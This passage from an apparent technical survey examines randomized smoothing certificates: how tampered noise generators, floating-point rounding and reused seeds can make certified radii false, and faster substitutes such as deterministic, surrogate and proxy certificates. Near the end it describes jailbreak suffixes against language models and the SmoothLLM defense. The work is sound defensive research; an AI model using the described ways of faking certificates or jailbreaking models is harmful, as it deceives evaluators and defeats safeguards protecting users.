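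The lopsided noise shows how the wrong shape can inflate a radius. At the strongest setting, all the noise is positive, so it brightens each pixel by 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.15. The noisy images f votes on are therefore brighter on average and vary less. If f classifies them consistently, the vote count rises, and CERTIFY still multiplies by 0.25 to compute the radius.

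The factor of 81 sounds worse than it is because that image's original radius was tiny. It must have been below 0.01, since no radius can exceed about 0.80 with these settings. An inflated radius may also still be correct, and Dahiya and colleagues didn't search for label changes inside the inflated radii. They relied on the finding by Cohen and colleagues that attacks succeed more often the farther they go beyond the certified radius.

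The strongest lopsided setting would also be fairly easy to notice, because it produces the same distribution as one of the outright replacements, which cut the number of correctly labeled images from 374 to 314. The mild settings are a more realistic threat because they change less.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a suite of 15 statistical tests for random number generators used in cryptography. Three of these tests, including the frequency test, detected every generator altered by Dahiya and colleagues when given a million bits. Dahiya and colleagues say that the suite misses their attacks, but this is true only of short streams. NIST's minimum length for the three tests is 100 bits, and the mildest alterations became detectable only above about 100,000 bits. Certifying a single CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies uses nearly two billion bits at 64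 bits per number, which is more than enough for these tests.

They also ran the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether numbers follow a bell curve, on 5,000 draws from each lopsided or concentrated generator. The test detected all of them except the mildest concentrated one, whose p-value of 0.045 was above 0.01, the cutoff NIST recommends for its own tests.

Dahiya and colleagues propose a separate randomness standard for machine learning, because cryptography mainly needs unpredictable numbers, while smoothing also needs numbers with the right distribution. The standard would require testing around 100,000 Gaussian draws with several normality tests, since no single test caught every alteration. It would also require treating the code that produces the Gaussian distribution as security-critical and opening the generator's design to outside review. Running the NIST suite takes hours, so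 they suggest separate, lighter checks for systems in use.

Even a generator that no one has tampered with leaves a gap in the proof, because the seed fully determines its output. Voráček and Hein suggest using a cryptographically secure generator, meaning one whose output no practical test can distinguish from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. This closes the gap for practical purposes, because if such a generator made CERTIFY overestimate a probability noticeably more often than true randomness would, CERTIFY itself could be used as a test to distinguish the two. NumPy's standard generator is designed for simulation and doesn't meet this requirement, although Dahiya and colleagues describe it as cryptographically secure.

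### Rounding in the radius

Computers usually store real numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, about seven in single precision and sixteen in double precision. After each calculation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) looked for cases where rounding made a certified radius slightly too large. It started with two-class linear classifiers, whose exact radius has a simple formula. For one handwritten digit, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925, and a perturbation of computed norm 333.6087764918924 changed the label. On randomly generated linear classifiers, this kind of search succeeded about half the time. When the perturbation's true norm, not just its computed norm, had to be within the radius, the success rate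 fell to about 5 percent.

An error in the thirteenth decimal place makes the certificate false, but it doesn't matter in practice for an image. Extreme numbers can cause larger errors. Jin and colleagues produced an error of about 1,000 by using pixel values in the billions.

Their repair is interval arithmetic. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounds the limits outward, and reports the lower limit of the radius. With this change, their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded.

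They also attacked smoothed classifiers for handwritten zeros and ones, and reported success for up to 21 percent of certified images with α = 0.001. Rounding probably explains little of this, because success fell when they used more noisy copies, which reduce sampling error but don't make the arithmetic more precise. With 10,000 copies instead of 100, the success rate fell from 21.1 to 4.8 percent at the highest noise level and from 0.24 to 0.05 percent at the lowest.

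Voráček and Hein couldn't reproduce the result. They point out that the attack counted any change in a majority vote as a success, even if the vote was nearly tied, and that it tried up to 1,000 candidates per image, so some were likely to succeed by luck. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how their success rate relates to α.

### Rounding in the noise

Voráček and Hein found a more serious problem, which arises when the computer adds noise to the image. The radius theorem works because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, but after rounding they may hardly overlap.

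They illustrate this with a toy format that stores each number in 8 bits. In this format, the next number after −4.5 is −4.25. Adding these to 6.5 gives 2 and 2.25, so no noise added to 6.5 can produce 2.125, even though the format can store it. A program that receives 2.125 can therefore rule out 6.5 as the original number.

Real floating-point formats have the same property in their last digits. Voráček and Hein built a classifier for a single pixel that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic it would return class 1 for every input. On a computer, with noise of σ = 0.5, it returned class 1 for essentially all noisy copies of 210/255 but only 46 percent of noisy copies of 0. CERTIFY gives 210/255 a radius of 1.9, but the smoothed classifier changes its answer at 0, which is 0.82 away.

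This certificate is false in practically every run. With α = 10⁻⁹ the radius would still be about 1.77.

The effect compounds across pixel values. Suppose each noisy value from one image has a 99 percent chance of being one that a second image could also produce. For 1,536 such values, half of those in a CIFAR-10 image, the chance that the second image could produce all of them is about 2 in 10 million. A sample of 100,000 noisy copies of the first image would then probably contain none that the second could have produced. Without some assumption about f, we could infer almost nothing about the second image from the votes.

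Voráček and Hein used this to construct a two-class classifier for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Standard smoothing certifies every image at radius 3, although the label changes within distance 1 of each image. They warn that a company could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to fake its results on a known test set. They compare this to the car makers whose engines detected emissions tests.

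For ordinary networks, they found no sign of the problem. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy with their repaired method differed from the standard method by at most one percentage point, which different noise draws could explain. This is reassuring, but it doesn't prove the problem is absent, because nobody can usefully bound how much a deep network might amplify a rounding error. For the networks they considered, the standard bound ranges from 10³⁰ to 10¹³⁰.

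Voráček and Hein avoid adding floating-point noise by drawing each noisy pixel directly from a fixed grid of values, such as multiples of 1/255. They calculate in high precision how often a pixel with Gaussian noise would round to each grid value, then use random 64-bit integers to draw values with those probabilities. They assume only access to a fair coin. For 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph, the chance that even one pixel is wrong is below 4 in a million. The program can also detect draws that might be wrong and count them against the certificate.

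The repair adds almost no running time if the program draws the noise once and uses it for the whole test set. With 10,000 copies, certifying an ImageNet photograph took 8.67 seconds, compared with 8.65 for the standard method. Drawing new noise for every photograph raised this to 129 seconds. Sharing noise doesn't change each certificate's failure probability or the expected number of false certificates, but one unlucky draw can now affect many images. The Bernstein correction for certified accuracy no longer applies, because it needs independent runs.

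The repaired certificate applies to a smoothed version of "round, then run f," so the deployed system has to round too. Similarly, according to *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026), if software clips or rescales a sound recording after adding noise, the certificate is still valid, but for the classifier that includes the clipping or rescaling.

Hardware can also change f. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, which varies between computing environments. A network certified on one machine may therefore behave slightly differently on another.

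### Fixed and reused noise

Developers often fix the seed so that a program gives the same output every time. This is harmless for a certification run if nobody used the same noise to choose the image or train the network. Trying many seeds and publishing the best result is the same as rerunning CERTIFY, so each seed counts as a run.

If a deployed system uses one fixed seed for every query, it computes a vote over the same set of shifts each time instead of estimating g with fresh noise. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this vote is robust to an attacker who knows the seed.

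Suppose 100 noise patterns, ε₁ to ε₁₀₀, are public. For any perturbation δ inside the certified radius, we could change f to return "umbrella" within 0.001 of each point x + δ + εᵢ. Fresh noise would practically never land in those 100 balls, so g and its certificate would be unaffected. But a vote using the 100 public patterns at x + δ would be 100 to 0 for "umbrella." A guarantee based only on p_A can't rule this out.

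Keeping the seed secret makes the first query as safe as it would be with fresh noise. But each answer reveals something about the fixed noise patterns, which an attacker can use to choose the next image. The bound for repeated queries requires noise that is independent of the attacker's choice, so Zargarbashi and colleagues assume new noise for every query.

Fixed noise held up about as well as fresh noise in tests by Lucas and colleagues. It also makes such testing easier, because an evaluator can check a grid of nearby images knowing that each answer will stay the same. Neither advantage provides a certificate. A system that needs reproducible answers can instead use a cryptographically secure generator with a secret key and a new counter value for each query, which lets an auditor with the key recreate any vote.

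In *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023) reuse seeds while keeping the guarantee. This saves work when a developer modifies a certified network, for instance by storing its weights with fewer digits.

1. While certifying the original network, save the seeds and the network's answers.
2. Recreate some of the same noisy copies and run the modified network on them.
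3. Count how often the two networks disagree, and compute a Clopper–Pearson upper limit, ζ, on the true rate of disagreement.
4. Certify the modified network with radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low − ζ), provided that p_low − ζ is above one half.

The modified network can lose at most a share ζ of the top class's votes. If the first limit fails with probability at most α and the second with probability at most α_ζ, the new certificate fails with probability at most α + α_ζ. This union bound doesn't require the two estimates to be independent, so they can use the same noise.

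The method is faster because small proportions take fewer samples to estimate. In one comparison by Ugare and colleagues, estimating a proportion near 0.05 to a given accuracy took 41,500 samples, while one near 0.5 took 216,900. With 8-bit weights, the average ζ was 0.006 on ImageNet and 0.009 on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.5, a ζ of 0.006 reduces a radius of 0.421 to 0.410, but it would reduce the running example's radius from 1.145 to 1.060. Because the reduction is larger when p_low is near 1, the method samples the modified network directly for those inputs. Certification was up to 4.1 times faster.

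The two networks must not depend on the saved noise. A developer who tries many modifications and keeps the one with the best votes on the copies made with that noise has to either divide the failure probability among all the modifications tried or certify the chosen one with fresh noise. With that precaution, the same calculation could also transfer a certificate from one type of processor to another.

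### Faults compared with α

Let η be the chance that some fault in the noise, arithmetic or code makes a certificate false. The total chance of a false certificate is at most α + η. If η were 0.01 percent, lowering α from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ would cut this bound from 0.11 percent to about 0.01 percent, and lowering α further to 10⁻⁹ would barely change it.

Nobody has measured η for smoothing software in general, but known faults are far larger than a typical α. Khilji and colleagues found that an invalid formula in a published classifier gave false certificates to at least 9 percent of the images they checked. They don't claim their corrected certificates are safe from floating-point attacks, but they saved the vote counts so others can recompute the limits with more careful arithmetic.

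Seeds can also be too short for a very small α. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion different noise samples. If one of them produced a false certificate for an image, a randomly chosen seed would fail with probability at least 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. That is over 200,000 times the failure probability of 10⁻¹⁵ that a long-running service might allow for its millionth image.

Unlike bad luck in sampling, a fault in the random number generator or the arithmetic can affect every image at once, and rerunning the same code will repeat it. Once α is around 10⁻⁶, checking results with separately written code and a different generator is likely to prevent more false certificates than lowering α further.

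## Can the sampling be removed, or its guarantee replaced?

CERTIFY runs the network about 100,000 times per image, and its certificate can still be false because those runs only estimate p_A. Some researchers avoid the estimate by choosing noise with so few possible values that a computer can try them all. Others predict p_A with a formula or a second network, or accept a weaker guarantee to gain speed. Most of these methods still give a probability, but it may be over noise draws, draws from a fitted distribution, or a random choice of image.

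### Trying every noise pattern

If the noise has only a few possible values, one can run f on every noisy version of the input and count the answers. This gives the exact probabilities, so the certificate has no α.

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* removes the sampling for attacks that change pixels arbitrarily inside a small square, such as a sticker on a road sign. The "noise" blanks out everything except a vertical band s pixels wide, so the base classifier f sees only that band. An image w pixels wide has w such bands, counting those that wrap around the edge, so w runs of f cover every case. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the most votes.

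If each band is s pixels wide, a patch m pixels wide overlaps only m + s − 1 of the bands. In each of these, the attacker can at most remove a vote from the winner and add one to a rival, which cuts the lead by two. So the answer can't change if the lead is more than 2(m + s − 1) votes. For a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, a 5-by-5 patch and bands 4 pixels wide, the patch overlaps 8 of the 32 bands, so a lead of 17 votes is always enough.

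An earlier defense, designed for attackers who can change scattered pixels, showed the classifier a random selection of pixels. Its best setting for handwritten digits used 45 of the 784 pixels, which allows about 4 × 10⁷³ selections, so that method has to sample. The attacker's square is a single block, so hiding everything outside a band works just as well with far fewer patterns.

On CIFAR-10 with 5-by-5-pixel patches, the band method reached 57.6 percent certified accuracy, compared with 30.3 percent for the only earlier certified defense. On ImageNet with 42-by-42-pixel patches, it reached 13.9 percent. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) notes that, among faster patch defenses, one has much weaker guarantees and another offers no protection against patches even slightly larger than the size it was built for.

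The ℓ1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values. Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, found a way to enumerate the noise for this norm too. Their method replaces each pixel's value with a coarser one instead of adding a random amount to it. It draws a threshold between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the noise level. If the threshold is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 in two, and the method replaces the pixel's value with the midpoint of the part that contains it. If the threshold is above 1, the pixel becomes 0.5, which carries no information about its original value.

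After this step, two images differ at pixel i only if the threshold fell between their original values. This has probability |δᵢ|/(2λ), where δᵢ is the difference between those values. By the union bound, the two blurred images differ anywhere with probability at most ‖δ‖₁/(2λ), so no class's probability can change by more than that. The top class stays ahead whenever

‖δ‖₁ < λ(p_A − p_B).

The union bound doesn't require independent thresholds, so Levine and Feizi use one random number for the whole image and add a fixed offset to it for each pixel, wrapping around at 2λ. Image files store values in steps of 1/255, so only 2λ × 255 values of this random number need to be tried. At the highest noise level they tested, that is about 3,100 runs of f. With independent thresholds, the number of runs would be 3,100 raised to the power of the number of pixel values in the image.

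A pseudorandom generator chooses the offsets once, during training. The proof works for any fixed offsets, so the certificate holds even if an attacker knows them. Publishing the noise patterns of a Gaussian vote, by contrast, would void its certificate. The deployed system can also compute g's exact answer, so the same file always gets the same label and the system never abstains because of a small sample.

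On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy at ℓ1 radius 4.0 rose from 27 percent with sampled uniform noise to 36 percent. At the highest noise level, certifying an image took 0.41 seconds instead of 13.44. The accuracy gain at medium noise levels came mainly from removing the estimation error, and at high levels mainly from the new kind of noise, which left images easier for the network to classify.

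### Why this fails for Gaussian noise

Gaussian smoothing adds independent noise to every pixel value, so even noise rounded to a coarse grid has far too many combinations to try.

Sharing one draw among all the pixels would solve the counting problem but invalidate the certificate. Levine and Feizi show this with a two-pixel image and a classifier that returns class 1 if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. Adding the same random number to both pixels doesn't change their difference, so the noise has no effect on the classifier's answer. The smoothed classifier returns class 1 with probability 1 at (0.8, 0.2) and with probability 0 at (0.6, 0.4).

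The original example uses uniform noise, but it works for Gaussian noise as well. The radius formula would give an infinite radius at the first point, where p_A = 1, but the label changes at a Euclidean distance of 0.28. An attacker can move the image in any direction, so the noise has to smooth the classifier in every direction, but shared noise smooths it in only one.

For some special base classifiers, p_A can be computed without sampling. If f is linear, for example, p_A has a simple formula. Levine and Feizi also describe a deterministic method for Euclidean distance by Kao and colleagues. Its running time grows exponentially with the dimension, so it smooths only a small space inside the network and needs another technique to limit how much the earlier layers can amplify a perturbation. Kao and colleagues thought it unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

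An ℓ1 certificate is a poor substitute for a Euclidean one, because a perturbation of Euclidean norm r can have an ℓ1 norm as large as r√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so an ℓ1 radius of 4.0 guarantees a Euclidean radius of only 0.07. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) extends deterministic certificates to distance measures that count many small changes even more heavily than ℓ1 does. These measures are even further from the Euclidean norm, for which sampling remains the general method.

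### Replacing the noisy copies with a formula

Lin and colleagues propose Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which estimates p_A from a single pass through the network and its derivatives. It works as follows.

1. Run the network on the clean image up to its last layer, and compute how each internal feature would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.
2. Treat the network as if those responses stayed constant however large the noise. Gaussian noise on the image then produces roughly Gaussian noise in the network's raw class scores. The method also adds some uncertainty about the weights of the last layer.
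3. Replace the resulting distribution of class probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family of distributions over lists of positive numbers that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 lists from the Dirichlet distribution, and count how often the predicted class has the largest entry.
5. Compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound from this count, and put it into R = σΦ⁻¹(p_low).

Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes little compute. Certification took 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, one network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691.

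The confidence level in step 5 covers only the draws in step 4. It limits the chance of overestimating how often a Dirichlet draw favors the predicted class. A billion draws would determine that frequency almost exactly, but it could still be far from p_A because the procedure never runs f on a noisy image.

Lin and colleagues support the replacement in step 3 with a theorem that bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The bound has the form

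C · ‖Σ‖ + smaller terms,

where Σ describes the spread of the class scores and C is a constant that depends on the image. The theorem assumes that the spread is small. Nobody computes C, and the bound never enters the certificate. The proof also chooses the Dirichlet parameters by matching means and covariances, while the algorithm uses a different formula, so the theorem doesn't clearly apply to the distribution that the algorithm samples.

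A computed bound could in principle be subtracted from p_low. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.0002 can change any probability by at most 0.01. In the running example, lowering p_low from 0.99 to 0.98 would reduce the radius from 1.163 to 1.027. This kind of proof would therefore need a very small divergence, and it would still cover only step 3.

Step 2 is the larger problem. It treats the network's responses as constant, which is reasonable for tiny changes, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical norm of about 28. Lin and colleagues do not bound the resulting error.

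The paper's own results suggest that the formula greatly overstates p_A. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise and tested at σ = 0.5, ordinary sampling gave a certified accuracy of 0.8 percent at radius 0.5, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing gave 81.1 percent. Certifying that radius requires p_A to be at least 0.841. If the network returned the right class on 84 percent of noisy copies for four fifths of the images, ordinary sampling with 100,000 copies would have detected it, because at that sample size the Clopper–Pearson bound usually falls less than half a percentage point below the true value. Assuming both results come from the same network, as the description of the experiment implies, the formula overstates p_A for about 80 percent of the images.

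The radius theorem doesn't apply either if the certificate is read as a claim about the approximation rather than about f under noise. The theorem covers the average of one fixed function over Gaussian noise centered on the input, but this method builds a new linear approximation at every image. The stated confidence therefore doesn't cover the approximation error, and the reported radii are estimates without a guarantee. A fast estimate more accurate than this one could still help decide which images are worth certifying with real noisy copies.

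### Training a network to predict the vote

*RRISE* trains a second network, the surrogate, to predict from a clean image how f's votes would divide under noise. The training data come from ordinary sampling, with 10,000 noisy copies of each training image. The surrogate's prediction may be wrong, so a calibration step measures how much it tends to overstate the top class's share.

1. Set aside M images that the surrogate did not train on.
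2. For each one, record the surrogate's predicted class and its predicted probability, q_A.
3. Run f on noisy copies of the same image, and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound, with failure probability β, on the true probability of that class.
4. Subtract this bound from q_A to get the image's overstatement.
5. Sort the M overstatements from smallest to largest, and let b be the one at position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up.

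For example, with 999 calibration images and γ = 0.05, b is the 950th smallest overstatement. For a new image, the method certifies the radius σΦ⁻¹(q_A − b) if q_A − b is above one half. Certifying it takes one pass through the surrogate and no noise.

The guarantee is that q_A − b is at most the true p_A with probability at least 1 − β − γ. Suppose step 3 were also run on the new image. If that image comes from the same population as the calibration images, its overstatement is equally likely to fall at any of the M + 1 positions in the sorted list, so it exceeds b with probability at most γ. The Clopper–Pearson bound from this run would be too high with probability at most β. By the union bound, the probability that either happens is at most β + γ. Statisticians call this kind of argument conformal prediction.

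The probability is over the calibration images, their noise and a randomly chosen new image, so it doesn't describe the chance of error for any particular image. After calibration, the surrogate is deterministic, so if it overstates the radius for an image, it does so on every run.

*RRISE* reports that certified accuracy at radius zero stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the accuracy from ordinary sampling on four image datasets. An image counts at radius zero if the method labels it correctly and certifies a radius of any size.

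| Images | Ordinary sampling | *RRISE* |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 87.63% | 87.44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 70.88% | 70.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.75% | 33.91% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 27.98% | 27.43% |

Both methods allowed a 25 percent probability of failure instead of the usual 0.1 percent. This makes little difference for ordinary sampling, since with 10,000 copies even a failed bound is usually only slightly too high. The surrogate's failures have no similar limit, so it could be badly wrong about a quarter of the images and still satisfy the guarantee. On Tiny ImageNet, that is nearly as many images as it labeled correctly and certified.

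Reaching 0.1 percent would be hard. With γ = 0.001, the method needs at least 999 calibration images, and with exactly 999 the correction b is the largest overstatement among them. A single image with a very large overstatement could then make b so large that no certificates remain.

The guarantee also has a gap when there is an attacker. Under the certificate, g keeps its label near the photograph, but the system returns the surrogate's answer. The surrogate is an ordinary network that takes images without added noise, so a small perturbation might change its answer even where g's stays the same. The perturbation might also make the surrogate output a large radius for the altered image. The calibration argument can't rule this out, because it assumes images drawn at random from the population, and an attacker chose this one. *RRISE* is a fast way to estimate how robust g is on natural images.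 A system that has to withstand attacks would still have to estimate g by voting over noisy copies.

The surrogate saves computation overall only if it is used on many images. *RRISE* estimates that the sampling needed to create its training data takes as much computation as certifying 50,000 to 100,000 images directly with 10,000 copies each.

### Limiting the average rate of false approvals

Zargarbashi and colleagues also calibrate a substitute that takes less computation, but their guarantee allows for an attacker. They still choose the label with the ordinary smoothed classifier, by a vote over 50 noisy copies of the input. They then run the network on one more noisy copy and certify the label if the network's score for it is above a threshold. They call this rule a proxy certificate.

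A false approval occurs when an attacker has changed the label and the proxy approves anyway. The method guarantees that, averaged over future inputs, this happens at most a chosen percentage of the time, such as 5 percent, which the developer sets. The guarantee covers an attacker who chooses the worst perturbation of each image up to a stated radius r without knowing the noise.

The developer sets the threshold using 200 to 500 unlabeled calibration images, running the full sampling certificate once on each. Images that receive a certificate can't produce a false approval, except with the certificate's own small failure probability. The developer then adds noise to each image and looks for the lowest threshold at which the proxy rarely approves images without a certificate.

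"Rarely" has to mean less than 5 percent, because an attacker can raise the approval rate. The proxy decides from a noisy copy, so the worst-case curve from the radius theorem limits how far the rate can rise. To stay under 5 percent at distance r, the rate on unperturbed images must be at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

At σ = 0.5, this is 2.7 percent for r = 0.14, 0.4 percent for r = 0.5, and 0.08 percent for r = 0.75. The method also counts one extra failure to correct for the finite calibration set, which adds 0.2 percent with 500 images. Because this is more than 0.08 percent, no threshold can meet the requirement at r = 0.75, and the results for this version of the method stop at r = 0.5.

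Zargarbashi and colleagues report these results for ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14. The certified share includes images with a wrong label.

| Method | Certified share | Runs for the certificate | Runs including the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 70.06% | 1,950 | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.11% | 1 | 51 |
| Proxy first, then sampling if it rejects | 72.35% | 779 | 829 |

The proxy alone is 39 times as fast as sampling once the label is included. Its certified accuracy was 48.5 percent, compared with 56.1 percent for sampling and 41.2 percent for the best deterministic network listed. The comparison with the deterministic network favors the proxy, because the network's result is a guarantee for each image and the proxy's is not. The proxy falls further behind sampling at larger radii. At r = 0.5, it certified 29 percent of the images and sampling certified 55 percent.

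The combined method certified 2.29 percentage points more images than sampling did, which equals the measured rate at which the proxy approved images that sampling could not certify. Some of these images may be robust, but nobody has shown that they are. They make up about 4 percent of the proxy's approvals when it is used alone.

The proof treats the proxy as a single fixed rule, but the published algorithm checks the score of whichever label the vote returned. During calibration that is the original label, but after a successful attack it is a different one, whose score was not checked then. The algorithm would fit the proof if it approved whenever the highest score among all classes passed the threshold. In the paper's tests against an attack designed for smoothed classifiers, false approvals stayed below the tolerance, so the practical effect may be small.

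### What an average guarantee gives up

CERTIFY's guarantee is pointwise, meaning it holds separately for each input. *RRISE* and the proxy have marginal guarantees, which hold only on average over inputs from some population.

A marginal guarantee limits only the average failure rate, so failures can cluster. If ImageNet's 1,000 classes were equally common, a proxy could falsely approve every image in 50 of them and still meet a 5 percent tolerance. The guarantee would not protect someone who mostly submits photographs from those classes. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that the risk can exceed the tolerance in particular regions and rare classes.

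Like α, the tolerance limits errors as a share of all inputs, not as a share of approved inputs. If the proxy approves 56 percent of inputs, up to about 9 percent of its approvals could be false.

The guarantee holds only while clean images come from the same population as the calibration images. If a service calibrates on daytime photographs and users start sending night scenes, the guarantee no longer applies until the service recalibrates. It still holds if an attacker alters each clean image within the radius, but not if the attacker controls which clean images arrive. For example, it does not cover an attacker who can search for a photograph on which the proxy fails and then submit it repeatedly.

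The average also covers possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too lenient for every later input. In one ImageNet test with a larger network, the measured rate was 5.79 percent, above the 5 percent tolerance. CERTIFY's errors come from fresh noise on each image, so an unlucky run on one image doesn't affect the next.

Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the proxy for uses that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate. That seems right. The second use requires little trust in the proxy, as long as sampling checks the inputs that matter most.

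### Certifying the output that users receive

All the certificates so far concern g, which a deployed system only approximates. Another approach guarantees the output that the system computes from a finite number of random samples. It is especially useful for regression, where the model predicts numbers instead of a class.

A single extreme prediction can shift the average over N noisy copies of an input by any amount, so Rekavandi and colleagues sort the predictions, discard a fixed share at each end, and average the rest. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* restates their method and its guarantee.

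Suppose we want the output to stay within a certain range, and the method discards the lowest 20 and the highest 20 of 100 predictions. If at most 20 predictions fall outside the range, every prediction that remains is inside it, and so is their average. The guarantee then takes two steps. The worst-case curve gives the lowest possible probability, p′, that a single noisy prediction falls in the range after the attack, and the output is in the range with probability at least

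P(Bin(100, p′) ≥ 80).

If σ = 0.5 and each prediction is in the range with probability 0.99 before the attack, then at distance 0.5, p′ is 0.908 and the trimmed average stays in the range with probability at least 99.97 percent. Without trimming, the proof would need all 100 predictions to be in the range, which has a probability of less than 0.01 percent. At distance 1.0, p′ is 0.628, and the guaranteed probability falls below 0.1 percent even with trimming. Discarding more predictions would help, just as certifying a minimum lead helps a classifier whose vote is nearly tied.

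This probability is over the noise that produces the output. The starting value of 0.99 has to come from a separate certification sample, with its own failure probability β, so the full guarantee has two levels. With confidence 1 − β over the certification sample, the output will be in the range with at least the stated probability over the noise drawn later.

When there are several plausible answers, their average can be useless. For example, a driver at a junction may turn left or wait, but nobody would take the average of those two paths. The clustered method groups similar predictions, takes a trimmed average within each group, and picks one group at random, with probability equal to its share of the predictions. The certificate gives the probability that the output lands in one of several boxes, one around each group.

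In a test with recorded driving decisions, the clustered method made a risky choice in 2.5 percent of 200 cases, compared with 16.5 percent for plain trimming and 7.5 percent for plain averaging. In one set of 100 simulated drone flights, 10 crashed with the clustered method, 41 with plain trimming and 36 with no smoothing. The certificate covers each control step separately, so it doesn't guarantee a safe flight.

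The clustered certificate also requires that boxes with sides parallel to the axes separate the groups, and that the boxes' boundaries stay the same for every input within the certified distance. The algorithm draws those boundaries from predictions around the original input. A deployed system that receives only the altered input would draw slightly different ones, and the theorem would no longer apply. The system could reuse stored boundaries, but only if it knew which original input they belonged to.

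### Language models

Some defenses for language models also cluster noisy outputs, but *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* notes that they discard the small clusters. Discarding them isn't safe for a car or a drone, because an unlikely outcome may be the dangerous one.

The best-known smoothing defense for language models is SmoothLLM, which Robey and colleagues proposed in 2023. It guards against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers), especially those that add a string of odd characters to a harmful request. SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge labels each answer as harmful or not, and the system returns an answer whose label matches the majority.

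The guarantee assumes that the added string stops working once k of its characters change. The chance s that random changes disable the attack in one copy is then a matter of counting, and the defense succeeds with probability

P(Bin(N, s) ≥ N/2).

With s = 0.8 and ten copies, this is 99.4 percent. With s = 0.4 it is 37 percent, and using 100 copies would lower it to about 3 percent, because at this value of s, adding copies makes the vote more likely to be wrong.

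This is a probability for the actual output, over the random character changes, and it doesn't require an estimate of p_A. But it depends on k, which is an assumption about the attack. Real attacks often weaken gradually as characters change instead of failing after a fixed number of changes. A jailbreak that rephrases the request in ordinary language may still work after many characters change, in which case the formula doesn't apply.

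Kumarappan and Mehrotra proposed a more realistic version in 2025, in which an attack can still work with probability up to ε after k changes. The chance of disabling the attack in one copy is then at least (1 − ε) times the chance of making k changes. If that chance is 0.8 and ε is 0.1, the guarantee for ten copies falls from 99.4 to 96.6 percent. Unlike Gaussian smoothing, this version has to assume a value of ε based on experiments with known attacks, so the result is a forecast for similar attacks.

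### The guarantees side by side

| Method | Object certified | Source of the probability | Pointwise or marginal | Cost per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERTIFY | g's label within a Euclidean radius | Noise draws | Pointwise | About 100,000 runs |
| Band smoothing for patches | g's label under any patch of a given size | None | Pointwise | One run per band (32 on CIFAR-10) |
| Deterministic ℓ1 smoothing | g's label within an ℓ1 radius | None | Pointwise | Up to about 3,100 runs in the tests |
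| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing | A fitted approximation, with no proven link to g | Draws from the fitted distribution | Neither, for g | One run with derivatives, plus cheap draws |
| *RRISE* | g's label near a natural image | Calibration images, their noise and a random new image | Marginal | One run of the surrogate |
| Proxy certificate | The vote's label within a Euclidean radius | Calibration images, a random clean image and noise | Marginal | 51 runs |
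| Trimmed or clustered smoothing | The range of the finite output | Noise in the output, plus a separate certification sample | Pointwise | N runs per output, plus the certification sample |
| SmoothLLM | The finite vote on a jailbreak prompt | Random character changes | Pointwise, if the assumption about k holds | N runs of the language model |
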